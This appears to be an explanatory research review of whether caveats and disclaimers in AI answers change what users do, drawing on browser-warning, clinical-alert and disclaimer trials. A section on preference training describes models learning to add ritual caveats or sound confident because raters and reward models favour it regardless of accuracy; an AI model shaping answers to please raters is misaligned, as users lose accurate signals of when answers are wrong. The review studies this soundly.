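# Do routine caveats in AI answers change what users do, or only please raters?

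## What a ritual caveat is and how to test one

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write fluently, but some of their answers are wrong. Many answers therefore come with a caveat, which is any wording that warns that an answer may be wrong, incomplete or no substitute for an expert. Companies put some caveats in the interface around the answer, and the model writes others into the answer itself. Researchers have asked whether caveats change what people do with the answers, and whether models learned to write them because the people who scored answers during training liked them.

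This invented but ordinary example contains the main types of caveat. Someone who takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, asks ChatGPT whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. ChatGPT replies that ibuprofen can make the drug less effective and strain the kidneys, and that regular use is the main worry. It then adds, "I'm not sure, but one or two tablets are unlikely to matter much." It ends by advising the user to speak to a doctor or pharmacist. The line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears at the bottom of the screen.

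The line at the bottom of the screen is a fixed disclaimer, which appears with every answer, whether it is about ibuprofen or the capital of Peru. "I'm not sure, but" is a hedge, wording inside an answer that expresses doubt about that answer. Some studies call a hedge a weakener and its opposite, such as "I'm sure it's", a strengthener. The advice to see a pharmacist is harder to classify. The model writes it, but may do so because of the topic, in much the same form on good medical answers and bad ones. If so, it is a ritual caveat, one whose appearance has little to do with whether the answer is likely to be wrong. It may still remind the reader that a mistake would be serious, but that is different information. Fixed disclaimers are always ritual caveats because they appear with every answer. A hedge becomes one if the model adds "I'm not sure" to answers regardless of their quality,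 which nobody can tell from a single answer.

OpenAI gives much the same warning outside the chat window. Its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* advises users to treat the output as a first draft, check important information and not mistake a confident tone for reliability. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that the company would keep advising people to double-check answers until the system was provably more reliable than a human expert in every domain, according to The Free Press Journal. This advice applies equally to all answers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave that has since been revised, also listed expressing uncertainty in the model's own answers as one way to reduce the impact of errors (OpenAI, 2025). But expressing uncertainty reduces the impact of an error only if somebody behaves differently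 after reading it.

### Doubt, checking and reliance

After reading the caveats, the person with the headache may doubt the answer, meaning they feel less sure of it. They may check it by ringing a pharmacist or reading the leaflet in the packet. And they may or may not take the tablet. Reliance means acting on the answer, whatever they think of it.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, draw the same distinction under the names skepticism, verification and reliance, and point out that each can easily occur without the others. People can suspect an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without finding anything wrong with it. They can also check and still miss the error, so studies need to record whether people checked separately from whether the check succeeded. Researchers have seldom done this. Nearly every study in the review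 measured reliance, while only two examined skepticism, and researchers mostly guessed the steps between a warning and a decision from the final result.

Some checking can be seen in real conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message from two public collections, using a language model to label each reply. Among the 368,644 replies that engaged with a checkable claim, 28.7% visibly questioned the answer, by asking for support ("What is your source?") or disputing it. After adjustment for topic, length, model and position in the conversation, the ratio of replies asking for support to replies that went along with the answer was about 10% higher when the answer contained uncertainty wording, and the same ratio for replies disputing the answer was about 4% higher. Both ratios were nearly 25% higher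 when the assistant had suggested checking or seeking confirmation.

These are associations, and models may well hedge on answers that users would have questioned anyway. The transcripts also don't show when a user confirms an answer in another tab and carries on, so that user counts as having accepted it unchecked. The small figure for hedges is therefore weak evidence that they prompt checking, and it is no evidence about how much users rely on the answers.

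### Why a trust rating will not do

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that reliance is a behaviour and that trust is only one of its causes. People also rely on a system to save time or effort. The easiest way to study a caveat is to show it to people and ask how much they trust the answer, but this doesn't measure whether they rely on it.

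One experiment suggests how far people's ratings of an assistant can differ from what they do with its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 undergraduates answer 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. For one group, the assistant was wrong in each of the first four conversations, and the participants learned the correct answer after each one. They noticed the errors, and at the end they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Yet 61% of them had adopted its answer in the fifth conversation.

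That figure overstates the assistant's influence, because the fifth question was one on which the participant had felt least confident, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Across the three groups, ratings fell in the same order as reliance: the assistant with a perfect record was rated 4.1, and 95% adopted its answer; the one that had been right half the time was rated 3.9, and 80% did; the one that was always wrong was rated 2.5, and 61% did. A rating can therefore rank assistants correctly and still be a poor guide to how often people will do as the assistant suggests. The instructions to all participants also included a fixed disclaimer, "The advisor may not always be correct". Because everyone received it, its effect is unknown, but participants who received it still relied on the assistant a great deal.

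Other studies support this. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the AI more followed its advice more, but the correlation was 0.425, so trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in following advice. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, students complained of AI's invented facts, shallow reasoning and bad mathematics but still relied on it heavily.

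Asking people directly about the caveat is worse still. In a small exploratory survey, Todkar (2026, *The Transparency Trap*) asked 52 people to rate from 1 to 5 how much "the disclaimer" had influenced their opinion of a paragraph. The average rating was 3.40 for paragraphs with a bold disclaimer and 3.12 for paragraphs with no disclaimer.

### When less reliance is no gain

Suppose a researcher avoids all this, records what people do, and finds that a caveat makes them follow fewer answers. Whether that helps them depends on which answers they stopped following. Appropriate reliance means following right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Following a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Underreliance can also do harm. For example, the person with the headache may go without a painkiller that would have been safe to take.

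In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. They criticize simpler measures. The rate at which people agree with an AI does not separate good agreement from bad. The accuracy of people's final decisions can also mislead, since anyone who accepts every answer from an assistant that is right 80% of the time will score 80% without having judged anything. Most of the studies therefore had people decide, see the advice, and decide again. The informative cases are those where the person and the AI disagree at the start, because they show whether people who began with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one, and whether people who began with a right answer kept it when the AI was wrong.

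Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 carry a caveat, an answer with a caveat is wrong 20% of the time, the same rate as answers overall, so the caveat doesn't help readers decide which ones to check. If the caveat instead appears on 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones, answers with a caveat are wrong 60% of the time and answers without one are wrong 10% of the time.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
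|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat on everything | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Selective caveat: answers that carry it | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Selective caveat: answers without it | 8 | 72 | 10% |

The selective caveat misses 8 errors and casts doubt on 8 sound answers, but it still helps a reader who has time to check only 20 answers against a reliable source. If every answer carries a caveat, the reader has to pick 20 at random, and on average finds 4 errors and ends with 84 correct answers. With the selective caveat, the reader checks the 20 answers that carry it, finds 12 errors, and ends with 92 correct answers.

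The uniform caveat can do harm if readers can't check the answers. Suppose a reader would otherwise follow all of 100 answers, 80 of which are right. The caveat makes the reader reject 30 at random and rely instead on personal judgment, which is right half the time. The reader now follows 14 wrong answers instead of 20, so a study that counted only those would find that the caveat helped. But the reader also rejects 24 right answers, and the total of correct decisions drops from 80 to 71.

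A newcomer who believes that the assistant never errs still learns something from a uniform caveat such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", but only the first time. A caveat can lose much of its use even if it doesn't appear on every answer. Biswas and Lin detected uncertainty wording in 62% of the answers from Grok, xAI's assistant. They matched phrases, so one hedged detail was enough to mark a whole answer, and they did not test accuracy. Still, if an assistant hedged 62 of 100 answers and 20 of the 100 were wrong, a reader who took every hedge seriously would have to check 62 answers to find at most 20 wrong ones.

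### How training could produce a caveat

A model fresh from learning to predict text does not yet behave like an assistant, and preference training is one of the main ways developers make it do so. The model writes two or more answers to the same request. A rater, a person who scores or compares answers, picks the better one. Many such choices make up the preference data, and from these a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the score a rater would give to an answer that nobody has rated. The developers then adjust the assistant, step by step, so that it produces answers the reward model scores highly. Features that raters consistently favoured become more common, including features that no rater would have thought to mention. (The mathematics of reward comes with InstructGPT, the OpenAI model in which hedging of this kind drew early notice.)

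Raters don't have to act on the answers they judge. Someone rating an answer about ibuprofen is not about to take the drug and may not know whether the answer is true. If raters slightly prefer a modest tone and cannot tell which answers are wrong, a model can earn slightly higher ratings by adding a ritual caveat to every answer. Raters who could spot the errors, and who rewarded doubt only in those answers, would push the model towards adding caveats only where it is likely to be wrong.

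Preference training may also teach models to drop hedges. Ibrahim and colleagues cite findings that raters often prefer answers that sound confident, correct or not, and that reward models tend to score certainty above accuracy. The same model could learn to add some caveats and drop others, if raters approve of the line about the pharmacist but mark down "I'm not sure".

### What would count as an answer

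The best evidence on whether a caveat changes what users do comes from a randomised comparison in which people see the same answers with or without it, some of the answers are wrong, and researchers record people's decisions. If reliance is the same in both groups, the caveat has had no effect that matters here, even if people report more doubt. If it makes people reject right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, it has produced general distrust. It succeeds only if the fall in reliance is concentrated on the wrong answers. A fixed disclaimer doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so it could succeed only by prompting people to check or think for themselves. A good trial of one would therefore also measure checking, and would last more than a few minutes, since people may stop noticing a warning they see every day.

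Testing whether caveats please raters requires different evidence. Preference data can show whether raters choose the caveated answer when two answers are otherwise alike. Researchers can add a caveat to an answer, or delete it, and see whether the reward model's score changes. They can also count a model's caveats before and after preference training. If raters don't prefer caveated answers and reward models don't score them higher, the caveats must have another source, perhaps the human writing from which the model first learned or instructions that the developer wrote. The interface disclaimer falls outside this question because the company adds it directly rather than training a model to produce it.

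Whether a caveat helps users and whether raters reward it are separate questions. Raters may reward a caveat that also helps users, and a caveat that helps nobody may be there for reasons unrelated to raters. Companies have legal reasons to keep one, for instance, although Blanchard and colleagues judge the protection to be limited. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on its website.

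## Browser security warnings and the effect of repetition

Browser security warnings are the best-measured example of a warning that people see repeatedly. When Chrome or Firefox flags a page as possibly dangerous, it shows a full-page warning in its place, and the user must either leave or click to continue, which researchers call "clicking through". The browser can record each decision, so researchers don't have to rely on users' reports of how worried they felt.

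### Twenty-five million warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers 25,405,944 malware, phishing and SSL warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013, using data from people who shared usage statistics with Google or Mozilla. Malware warnings appear when a site is on Google's list of sites that spread harmful software, and phishing warnings appear when it is listed as a site that tricks people into giving away passwords. An SSL warning appears when the browser cannot verify a site's certificate, the digital document that proves the site's identity. Someone may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have set up the certificate badly, and the browser usually cannot tell which.

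| Share of warnings that users clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users turned back at five of these six warnings, although many security experts had believed that users ignore warnings almost regardless of their content. Laboratory studies had reported that 55% to 80% of people clicked through slightly older versions of Firefox's SSL warning. Akhawe and Felt attributed part of the difference between those rates and their own to the laboratory setting, where people felt safe or wanted to finish the task. Their Firefox SSL figure is less reliable than their others because it is based on fewer than 11,000 warnings, shown to users of pre-release versions.

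The gap between the two SSL warnings is 37 points, and Akhawe and Felt examined five possible reasons for it. The number of clicks needed to get past the warning, three in Firefox and one in Chrome, probably mattered little. Of the people who made the first two clicks in Firefox, 84% also made the third, and Chrome's malware warning took more clicks to pass than Firefox's yet stopped fewer people. Differences between the two browsers' users could explain only a few points. The look of the warning probably contributed, since Firefox showed a policeman and the word "untrusted". Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures left out cases in which people might well have turned back, which could account for up to 15 points.

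The remaining reason is that Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone meets two sites with bad certificates, leaves the first, and visits the second nine times. In Firefox that person sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%, while in Chrome they see ten and click through nine, or 90%. So part of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates may come from counting the same decision repeatedly. Akhawe and Felt also suspected that Chrome users, who saw more warnings, paid less attention to each.

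People may also have responded to how often the warnings were right. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas earlier research had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular SSL sites triggered a false warning. In both browsers, people clicked through SSL warnings far more often than the other two kinds.

In Chrome, the most common SSL error was a certificate from an issuer that the browser did not trust. It accounted for 56% of SSL warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of them, about half within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates accounted for 17.6%, and users clicked through 57.4% of those, about half within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt read this as warning fatigue, since people dismissed the most frequent error fastest. But a site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, and regular visitors see that nothing bad seems to happen. They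 may have stopped noticing the warning, or they may notice it but no longer believe it, and click counts can't show which.

### What repetition does to attention

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal because the signal has been repeated, whether or not it is true. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) showed people security warnings in an fMRI scanner. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with later showings. The 25 participants each viewed 560 images, and the overall drop was large after 13 showings, according to Ars Technica's report *MRIs show our brains shutting down when we see security prompts* (2015).

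The researchers also tested polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time they are shown, and found that brain activity fell less for these. Of twelve variations, four held attention best: adding a symbol such as an exclamation mark, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle, and making it zoom in. In *From Warning to Wallpaper*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) then tested those four on 80 people using their own computers, tracking the mouse cursor as a stand-in for attention. According to Temple University's (2017) account of this research, a cursor heading straight for the "Agree" button suggests that the person is not reading, while a roundabout path suggests that they are. The changing warnings again produced less habituation.

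In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 22 people as they looked at security warnings and ordinary screenshots of programs such as Word and Excel. They showed 20 warnings and 20 screenshots six times each, along with 20 screenshots that appeared only once. Some brain areas responded more strongly to warnings than to screenshots, but in those areas the response fell with repetition at a similar rate for both. Ordinary screenshots contain no alarm that could turn out to be false, so repetition must have been enough to cause the fall, even without people learning that warnings in an experiment are harmless. General tiredness can't explain the fall either, because the screenshots that appeared only once still drew a stronger response than the final showings of the repeated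 images.

A single session gives little evidence of how people respond to warnings they see over several days. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day the participants saw 40 warnings four times each. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and half changed in appearance. Participants' eyes settled on a point in a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. The researchers estimated that changing the appearance slowed the fall in these eye fixations by about a third within a day and about a fifth from day to day.

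People can look less at a warning and still obey it, just as a driver stops at a familiar stop sign after only a glance. Vance and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in the imaging work and ran a second experiment to see what people did.

### Three weeks of risky apps

The researchers built an app store for Android phones and told students that it had nothing to do with the research team. Students were asked to install and rank three apps a day for 15 weekdays. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The instructions were to reject any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. All the students passed a quiz on these rules before they began. Of the 134 who started, 102 took part for long enough to count. They saw fewer than five warnings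 a day on average, and 2,695 of the warnings listed a forbidden permission.

Vance and colleagues showed 55 students a warning that always looked the same and 47 students a warning that changed its appearance every time, drawing on 16 designs. Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. By the end of the three weeks, the students with the unchanging warning rejected 55% and those with the changing one rejected 76%. The rejection rate therefore fell 32 points in the first group and 11 in the second, so changing the appearance prevented about two thirds of the decline.

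In a survey at the end, the students still rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.03 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.97 for the safe ones. Anyone who measured only stated concern would have concluded that the warning was working well.

Vance and colleagues raise a complication with their experiment. Installing a risky app never harmed the students, so they may have learned that the warnings were empty. The researchers call this the "crying wolf" effect. They answer that both groups had the same harmless experience, yet the group with the changing warning stayed much more careful. This is a good argument that habituation caused much of the difference. It is less helpful for explaining the 11-point fall that remained, which either habituation or the crying-wolf effect could have caused. A new design may also have slowed the crying-wolf effect itself, if students had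 to recognise a warning before they could apply what earlier ones had taught them.

### When the warning is usually wrong

The crying-wolf effect is a case of false-alarm learning, in which people ignore a warning because experience suggests it is usually wrong. It can look like habituation, but the person may read and understand the warning. Ignoring it may even be sensible. A doctor who has already checked that a patient tolerates two drugs together gains nothing from an alert about the combination every time they renew the prescription.

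Hospitals and clinics are a good place to study the effect of repetition because their record systems produce so many alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined about 1.6 million alerts received by 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. Most were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and the rest were warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders, while clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

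Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations. The first was desensitization, or habituation, in which an alert should work best when it is new and then become less effective. The second was overload, in which clinicians with complex work receive too many uninformative alerts and stop sorting the useful ones from the rest. The researchers could not review over a million alerts by hand to see which were useful, so they counted how many were repeats for the same patient and the same clinician within a year, because earlier research had found such repeats mostly uninformative.

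About a quarter of reminders were repeats of this kind. Clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder for each five-percentage-point increase in that share. They were also 30% less likely to accept one for each additional reminder per visit, which is consistent with overload. Acceptance of new reminders did not generally decline over time. Of the six new reminders the researchers could follow for at least six months, only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak and then a decline, probably because some patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

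If repetition alone had driven the clinicians' behaviour, acceptance of the new reminders should have fallen over the months, but it did not. Acceptance was lower where a higher share of reminders were repeats for the same patient. This supports false-alarm learning, though not conclusively, because the study was observational, it covered only six new reminders, and a repeat is only a rough proxy for a false alarm. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have habituated to the format before any of the six appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which responses to alerts about clinical trials did fall over time, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Both mechanisms probably operate in clinics, in proportions that vary by alert.

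Recent hospital research also points to uninformative alerts as a large part of the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review, covers 48 studies of alerting, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects. Staff who received many false alarms, or alarms that called for no action, began to ignore alarms and sometimes switched them off. This can end with staff not relying on the alerts at all, as one participant said in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". But researchers still often combine the two mechanisms. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review of drug-safety alerts, treats alert fatigue as a single construct and reports that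 the proposed remedies have been shown to be feasible only in single-site studies.

### Which remedy fits which cause

Changing how a warning looks or showing it less often can reduce habituation. The experiments by Vance and colleagues support both approaches, since changing the design preserved most of the students' caution and a day without warnings restored some attention. Rewording has weaker support than a visible change of design. Anderson and colleagues tested a change of signal word, the prominent word at the top of a warning, but it was not among the four variations that held attention best.

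If users ignore a warning because they have learned that it is usually a false alarm, the designer has to show it mainly when something is wrong, or stop repeating it after the user has dealt with the matter. Ancker and colleagues recommend cutting repeated alerts for the same patient, and cite a children's hospital where the share of drug interaction alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant ones.

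Rewording a warning doesn't make it more accurate. If a warning is wrong 49 times out of 50, rewriting it every day may get people to read it again, but they will still find that it is usually wrong, and they may learn this faster because they are paying attention. A more forceful design can make people obey for longer. When Google redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to steer users towards leaving, the share who left rose from 37% to 62%. This protects people whose connection is under attack, but it also turns more people away from safe sites with badly configured certificates, which is the browser equivalent of underreliance.

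Eliminating false alarms doesn't prevent habituation. Users will pay less attention to a warning the hundredth time they see it than the first, even if it is always right, though someone who has learned to trust it may need only a glance.

### How far this applies to AI caveats

A browser warning blocks the page until the user makes a choice, and leaving is an obvious safe option. Users can skip a caveat in an AI answer, and they have often read the answer before reaching it. Acting on a caveat is also usually harder than leaving a page, because checking an answer takes work. The click-through rates for browser warnings therefore can't be used to estimate precisely how well caveats work, and they probably overstate the effect.

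In an older experiment by Egelman and colleagues, summarised by Akhawe and Felt, 60 people who thought they were in a shopping study received phishing emails. The emails fooled 90% of those who saw a passive warning in Internet Explorer, which did not interrupt them. They fooled 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning and none of those who saw Firefox's. In another study, none of 16 people looked at the browser's padlock icon while browsing normally. The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is more like the padlock than a full-page warning because it does not interrupt the user.

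People very likely habituate to fixed disclaimers, since even the response to spreadsheet screenshots fell with repetition. It is less clear whether they habituate to hedges. A hedge may use the same few words each time, but it appears in a new answer to a new question, and the browser experiments did not test anything like that.

False-alarm learning may be the larger problem. If users read a fixed disclaimer as a warning about the answer above it, the disclaimer is a false alarm whenever that answer is right. When an assistant is right 95% of the time, 19 out of 20 disclaimers are false alarms, and that share rises as the assistant improves. Users who rarely check answers will also miss many of the errors, and each missed error will feel like another false alarm. Varying the disclaimer's wording would not change this.

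Routine caveats could also weaken the useful ones. The Neurosecurity Lab at Brigham Young University, the group behind the imaging studies, warns in its slides that frequent notifications probably habituate people to rare security messages that resemble them, and advises making security messages look distinct. In an experiment that Vance and colleagues describe, users saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its contents changed. Someone who has read "consult a professional" under hundreds of good answers may likewise miss the one warning that the dose is uncertain. But in a trivia experiment with an AI assistant, hedges that tracked its errors kept their effect over many questions.

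## Trials of the fixed "can make mistakes" disclaimer

A fixed disclaimer can lose its effect through repetition only if it has an effect when it is new. Few researchers have tested for that initial effect by giving people the same AI advice with and without a disclaimer and recording what they do. Two of the clearest trials seem to disagree: one found that a warning made no difference to medical students, while the other found that a reminder to verify helped people tell good advice from bad on logic questions.

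### Medical students and ambiguous cases

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short case descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one diagnosis, the researchers showed feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other. Students in one randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students then changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it.

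The two rates are almost equal, but the trial was too small to show that the warning has no effect. The odds of a change are the number of changed diagnoses divided by the number left unchanged, and an odds ratio of 1 would mean that the warning made no difference. The estimated odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Starting from a rate of 15.3%, that interval runs from roughly 8% to 32%. The results are therefore compatible with the warning either halving or doubling the rate at which students defer to ChatGPT.

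Students gave way in only about 15% of cases to begin with, which made an effect of the warning harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of a third, to about 10%, a trial would need about 600 independent decisions in each group. This trial had 558 across both groups, and they were not independent because each student made three.

Kıyak and colleagues think the low rate explains the result. In their view the students already gave ChatGPT so little credit that a warning had almost nothing left to remove, which they call a "behavioural floor". They support this with the weight of advice, a measure of how far people move towards the advice they receive:

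weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

The weight given to advice measures how far someone moves toward it, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. Someone who guesses that a jar holds 300 beans, reads advice saying 500 and settles on 400 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The students' average was 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research on advice. But the students could only keep or change a diagnosis, so each decision scored 0 or 1 and the average is the share of diagnoses that changed. The low average may also be weak evidence about ChatGPT's credibility, because the advice always contradicted the student and the case always supported both diagnoses equally well.

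The trial also can't measure overreliance. The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so students made no error whether they switched or refused.

The study found one hint that the warning made students think a little more. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the unwarned group. The p-value was .059, so a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time if the warning did nothing.

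### Law-school logic and jars of beans

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested 400 online workers in the United States on questions with known answers. Each person answered two difficult logic questions adapted from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. People first answered alone, then read advice generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was good or bad, and on the logic questions it was right half the time.

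One group of 100 people saw the same disclaimer after every piece of advice. It began with "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and included a warning that the assistant might not know the person's full situation. The control group saw the advice without a disclaimer.

Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice. From these they calculated how often people followed advice that would improve their answer and how often they followed advice that would not. The appropriate reliance ratio compares the two:

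appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often, so they are not telling them apart. On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed 71% of the good advice and 44% of the bad advice, for a reported ratio of 1.62 (the rounded percentages give 1.61, so the paper presumably used unrounded figures). The control group followed 66% of the good advice and 56% of the bad advice, for a ratio of 1.17. The disclaimer group therefore followed good advice 5 percentage points more often and bad advice 12 points less often. The difference between the two ratios had a p-value of .04.

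The researchers also tested two more elaborate changes to the advice. The first, uncertainty highlighting, used the probabilities that a language model gives to every possible next word or piece of a word. It coloured GPT-4o's words red if their probability was below about 37%, and pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. These probabilities concern the choice of words, so a true statement may be highlighted because there was another way to phrase it. The second change, the implicit answer, argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out.

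| Logic questions | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implicit answers reduced how often people followed bad advice at least as much as the disclaimer did. People in those groups also followed good advice less often, although that drop could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show that the disclaimer is better, because its ratio is close to the one for implicit answers and the researchers compared each change only with advice alone. The disclaimer is easier to use, though. People took significantly longer over highlighted advice and implicit answers, and they rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice.

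The disclaimer's advantage did not extend to the jar estimates. Since people could move part of the way towards an estimate, Bo and colleagues counted reliance in three ways: any noticeable movement towards the advice, movement of more than half the distance, and almost complete adoption. The disclaimer raised the ratio from 1.07 to 1.17 on the first count, from 1.32 to 1.38 on the second and from 1.45 to 1.91 on the third, but chance could easily explain all three differences. It did lower the average weight of advice (p = .03). On the strictest count, people with the disclaimer adopted 21% of bad estimates, compared with 32% without it, and 39% of good estimates, compared with 47%. Only the fall for bad estimates was statistically clear, but the pattern looks more like general caution than better judgment.

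Implicit answers reduced people's use of the estimates even more broadly. The researchers had removed the last step of the calculation, and many people apparently didn't think it worth doing. Counting any movement as use, they used 57% of the bad estimates instead of 85%, and 67% of the good ones instead of 91%.

The disclaimer did not make people's final answers detectably more accurate than the control group's on either task. It did have one useful effect on confidence. In the disclaimer group, people who followed bad advice on a logic question gained less confidence than people who followed good advice (p = .04), and no other group showed this difference.

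The review by Blanchard and colleagues presents the experiment as strong evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. The disclaimer results on logic questions suggest the opposite, because people changed which advice they followed while their ratings of its accuracy did not clearly fall. The review also states that the interventions generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which matches the original paper's abstract but omits the improvement on the logic questions.

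### How much weight the logic result can bear

The improvement could still be due to chance. Bo and colleagues tested three changes to the advice on logic questions and on the jar task, where they counted reliance in three ways. They calculated three measures each time, which produced 36 p-values. Twelve of these were for the appropriate reliance ratio, and only one of the 12, for the disclaimer on logic questions, was below .05. If none of the changes affected the ratio, 12 independent tests would still have a 46% chance of producing at least one p-value below .05. The tests were not independent, because the three counts for the jars reuse the same answers. Treating them as six tests, one for each change on each task, lowers the chance to 26%, which is still high.

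The p-values also appear to be one-sided, meaning that they count differences in only one direction. In one comparison, both groups had the same figure, 0.8, and the p-value was .5, whereas a two-sided test would have given a value close to 1. The p-value of .04 would be about .08 in a two-sided test. The 12-point difference also amounts to only about a dozen answers, because the disclaimer group gave about 200 answers to the logic questions, about half of them after bad advice.

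The logic result is therefore promising but needs repeating. Even if it is right, it doesn't contradict the medical-student result, because Kıyak and colleagues recorded only how often people deferred to the AI. With equal amounts of good and bad advice, participants in the logic experiment followed about 61% of it without the disclaimer and about 58% with it. A trial that recorded only that total would probably have found no effect.

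Wording is another possible reason why the two trials came out differently, but it can't account for the results alone. A disclaimer that asks people to do something may work better than one that only admits to mistakes. However, the warning shown to the medical students also asked them to check important information, and the reminder to verify, in exactly the same words, did not improve the ratio on the jars.

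The number of exposures doesn't explain much either. The medical students saw their warning up to three times and the online workers saw theirs four times, so neither group had long to get used to it. But the students' warning was almost the same as ChatGPT's own, so students who used ChatGPT regularly may already have stopped noticing it, while the longer reminder would have been new to most people. Neither trial tested this.

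Both trials had people answer on their own first, so this step can't explain the difference. But it limits what we can learn from either trial about ordinary use, because, as Bo and colleagues point out, answering first itself makes people think. Someone who asks a chatbot straight away has done less thinking, so a disclaimer might help them more. It might also help them less, because they have no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's or use instead.

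A better explanation may be that people could check some of the answers and not others. The researchers asked the online workers not to use outside sources, so the workers could verify an answer only by thinking again. This can work for a logic question, which contains everything needed to solve it. It works less well for a photograph in which many of the beans are hidden, and it can't reveal the right diagnosis when the case fits two. If so, a disclaimer helps when it prompts a check that people can do on the spot. But this explanation was developed after the results were known, and neither trial was designed to test it.

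### A tutor that was often wrong

The trial closest to ordinary use took place in a university databases course in Canada in March and April 2024. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave students a tutor built on GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, for an extra-credit assignment. Of the 219 students, 199 completed it. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers instructed the tutor to end every response by mentioning its limitations and asking the student to be careful about accuracy.

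The students answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. The question was hard, the tutor often explained it badly, and revising lowered the average score, by 0.14 out of 1.0 for students without the disclaimer and by 0.05 for those with it (p = .06). Students with the disclaimer also changed fewer of their selections, 1.04 on average compared with 1.26, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size (p = .19). The clearest difference was that they wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words compared with 22 (p = .03). The researchers suggest that cautious students explained themselves more fully.

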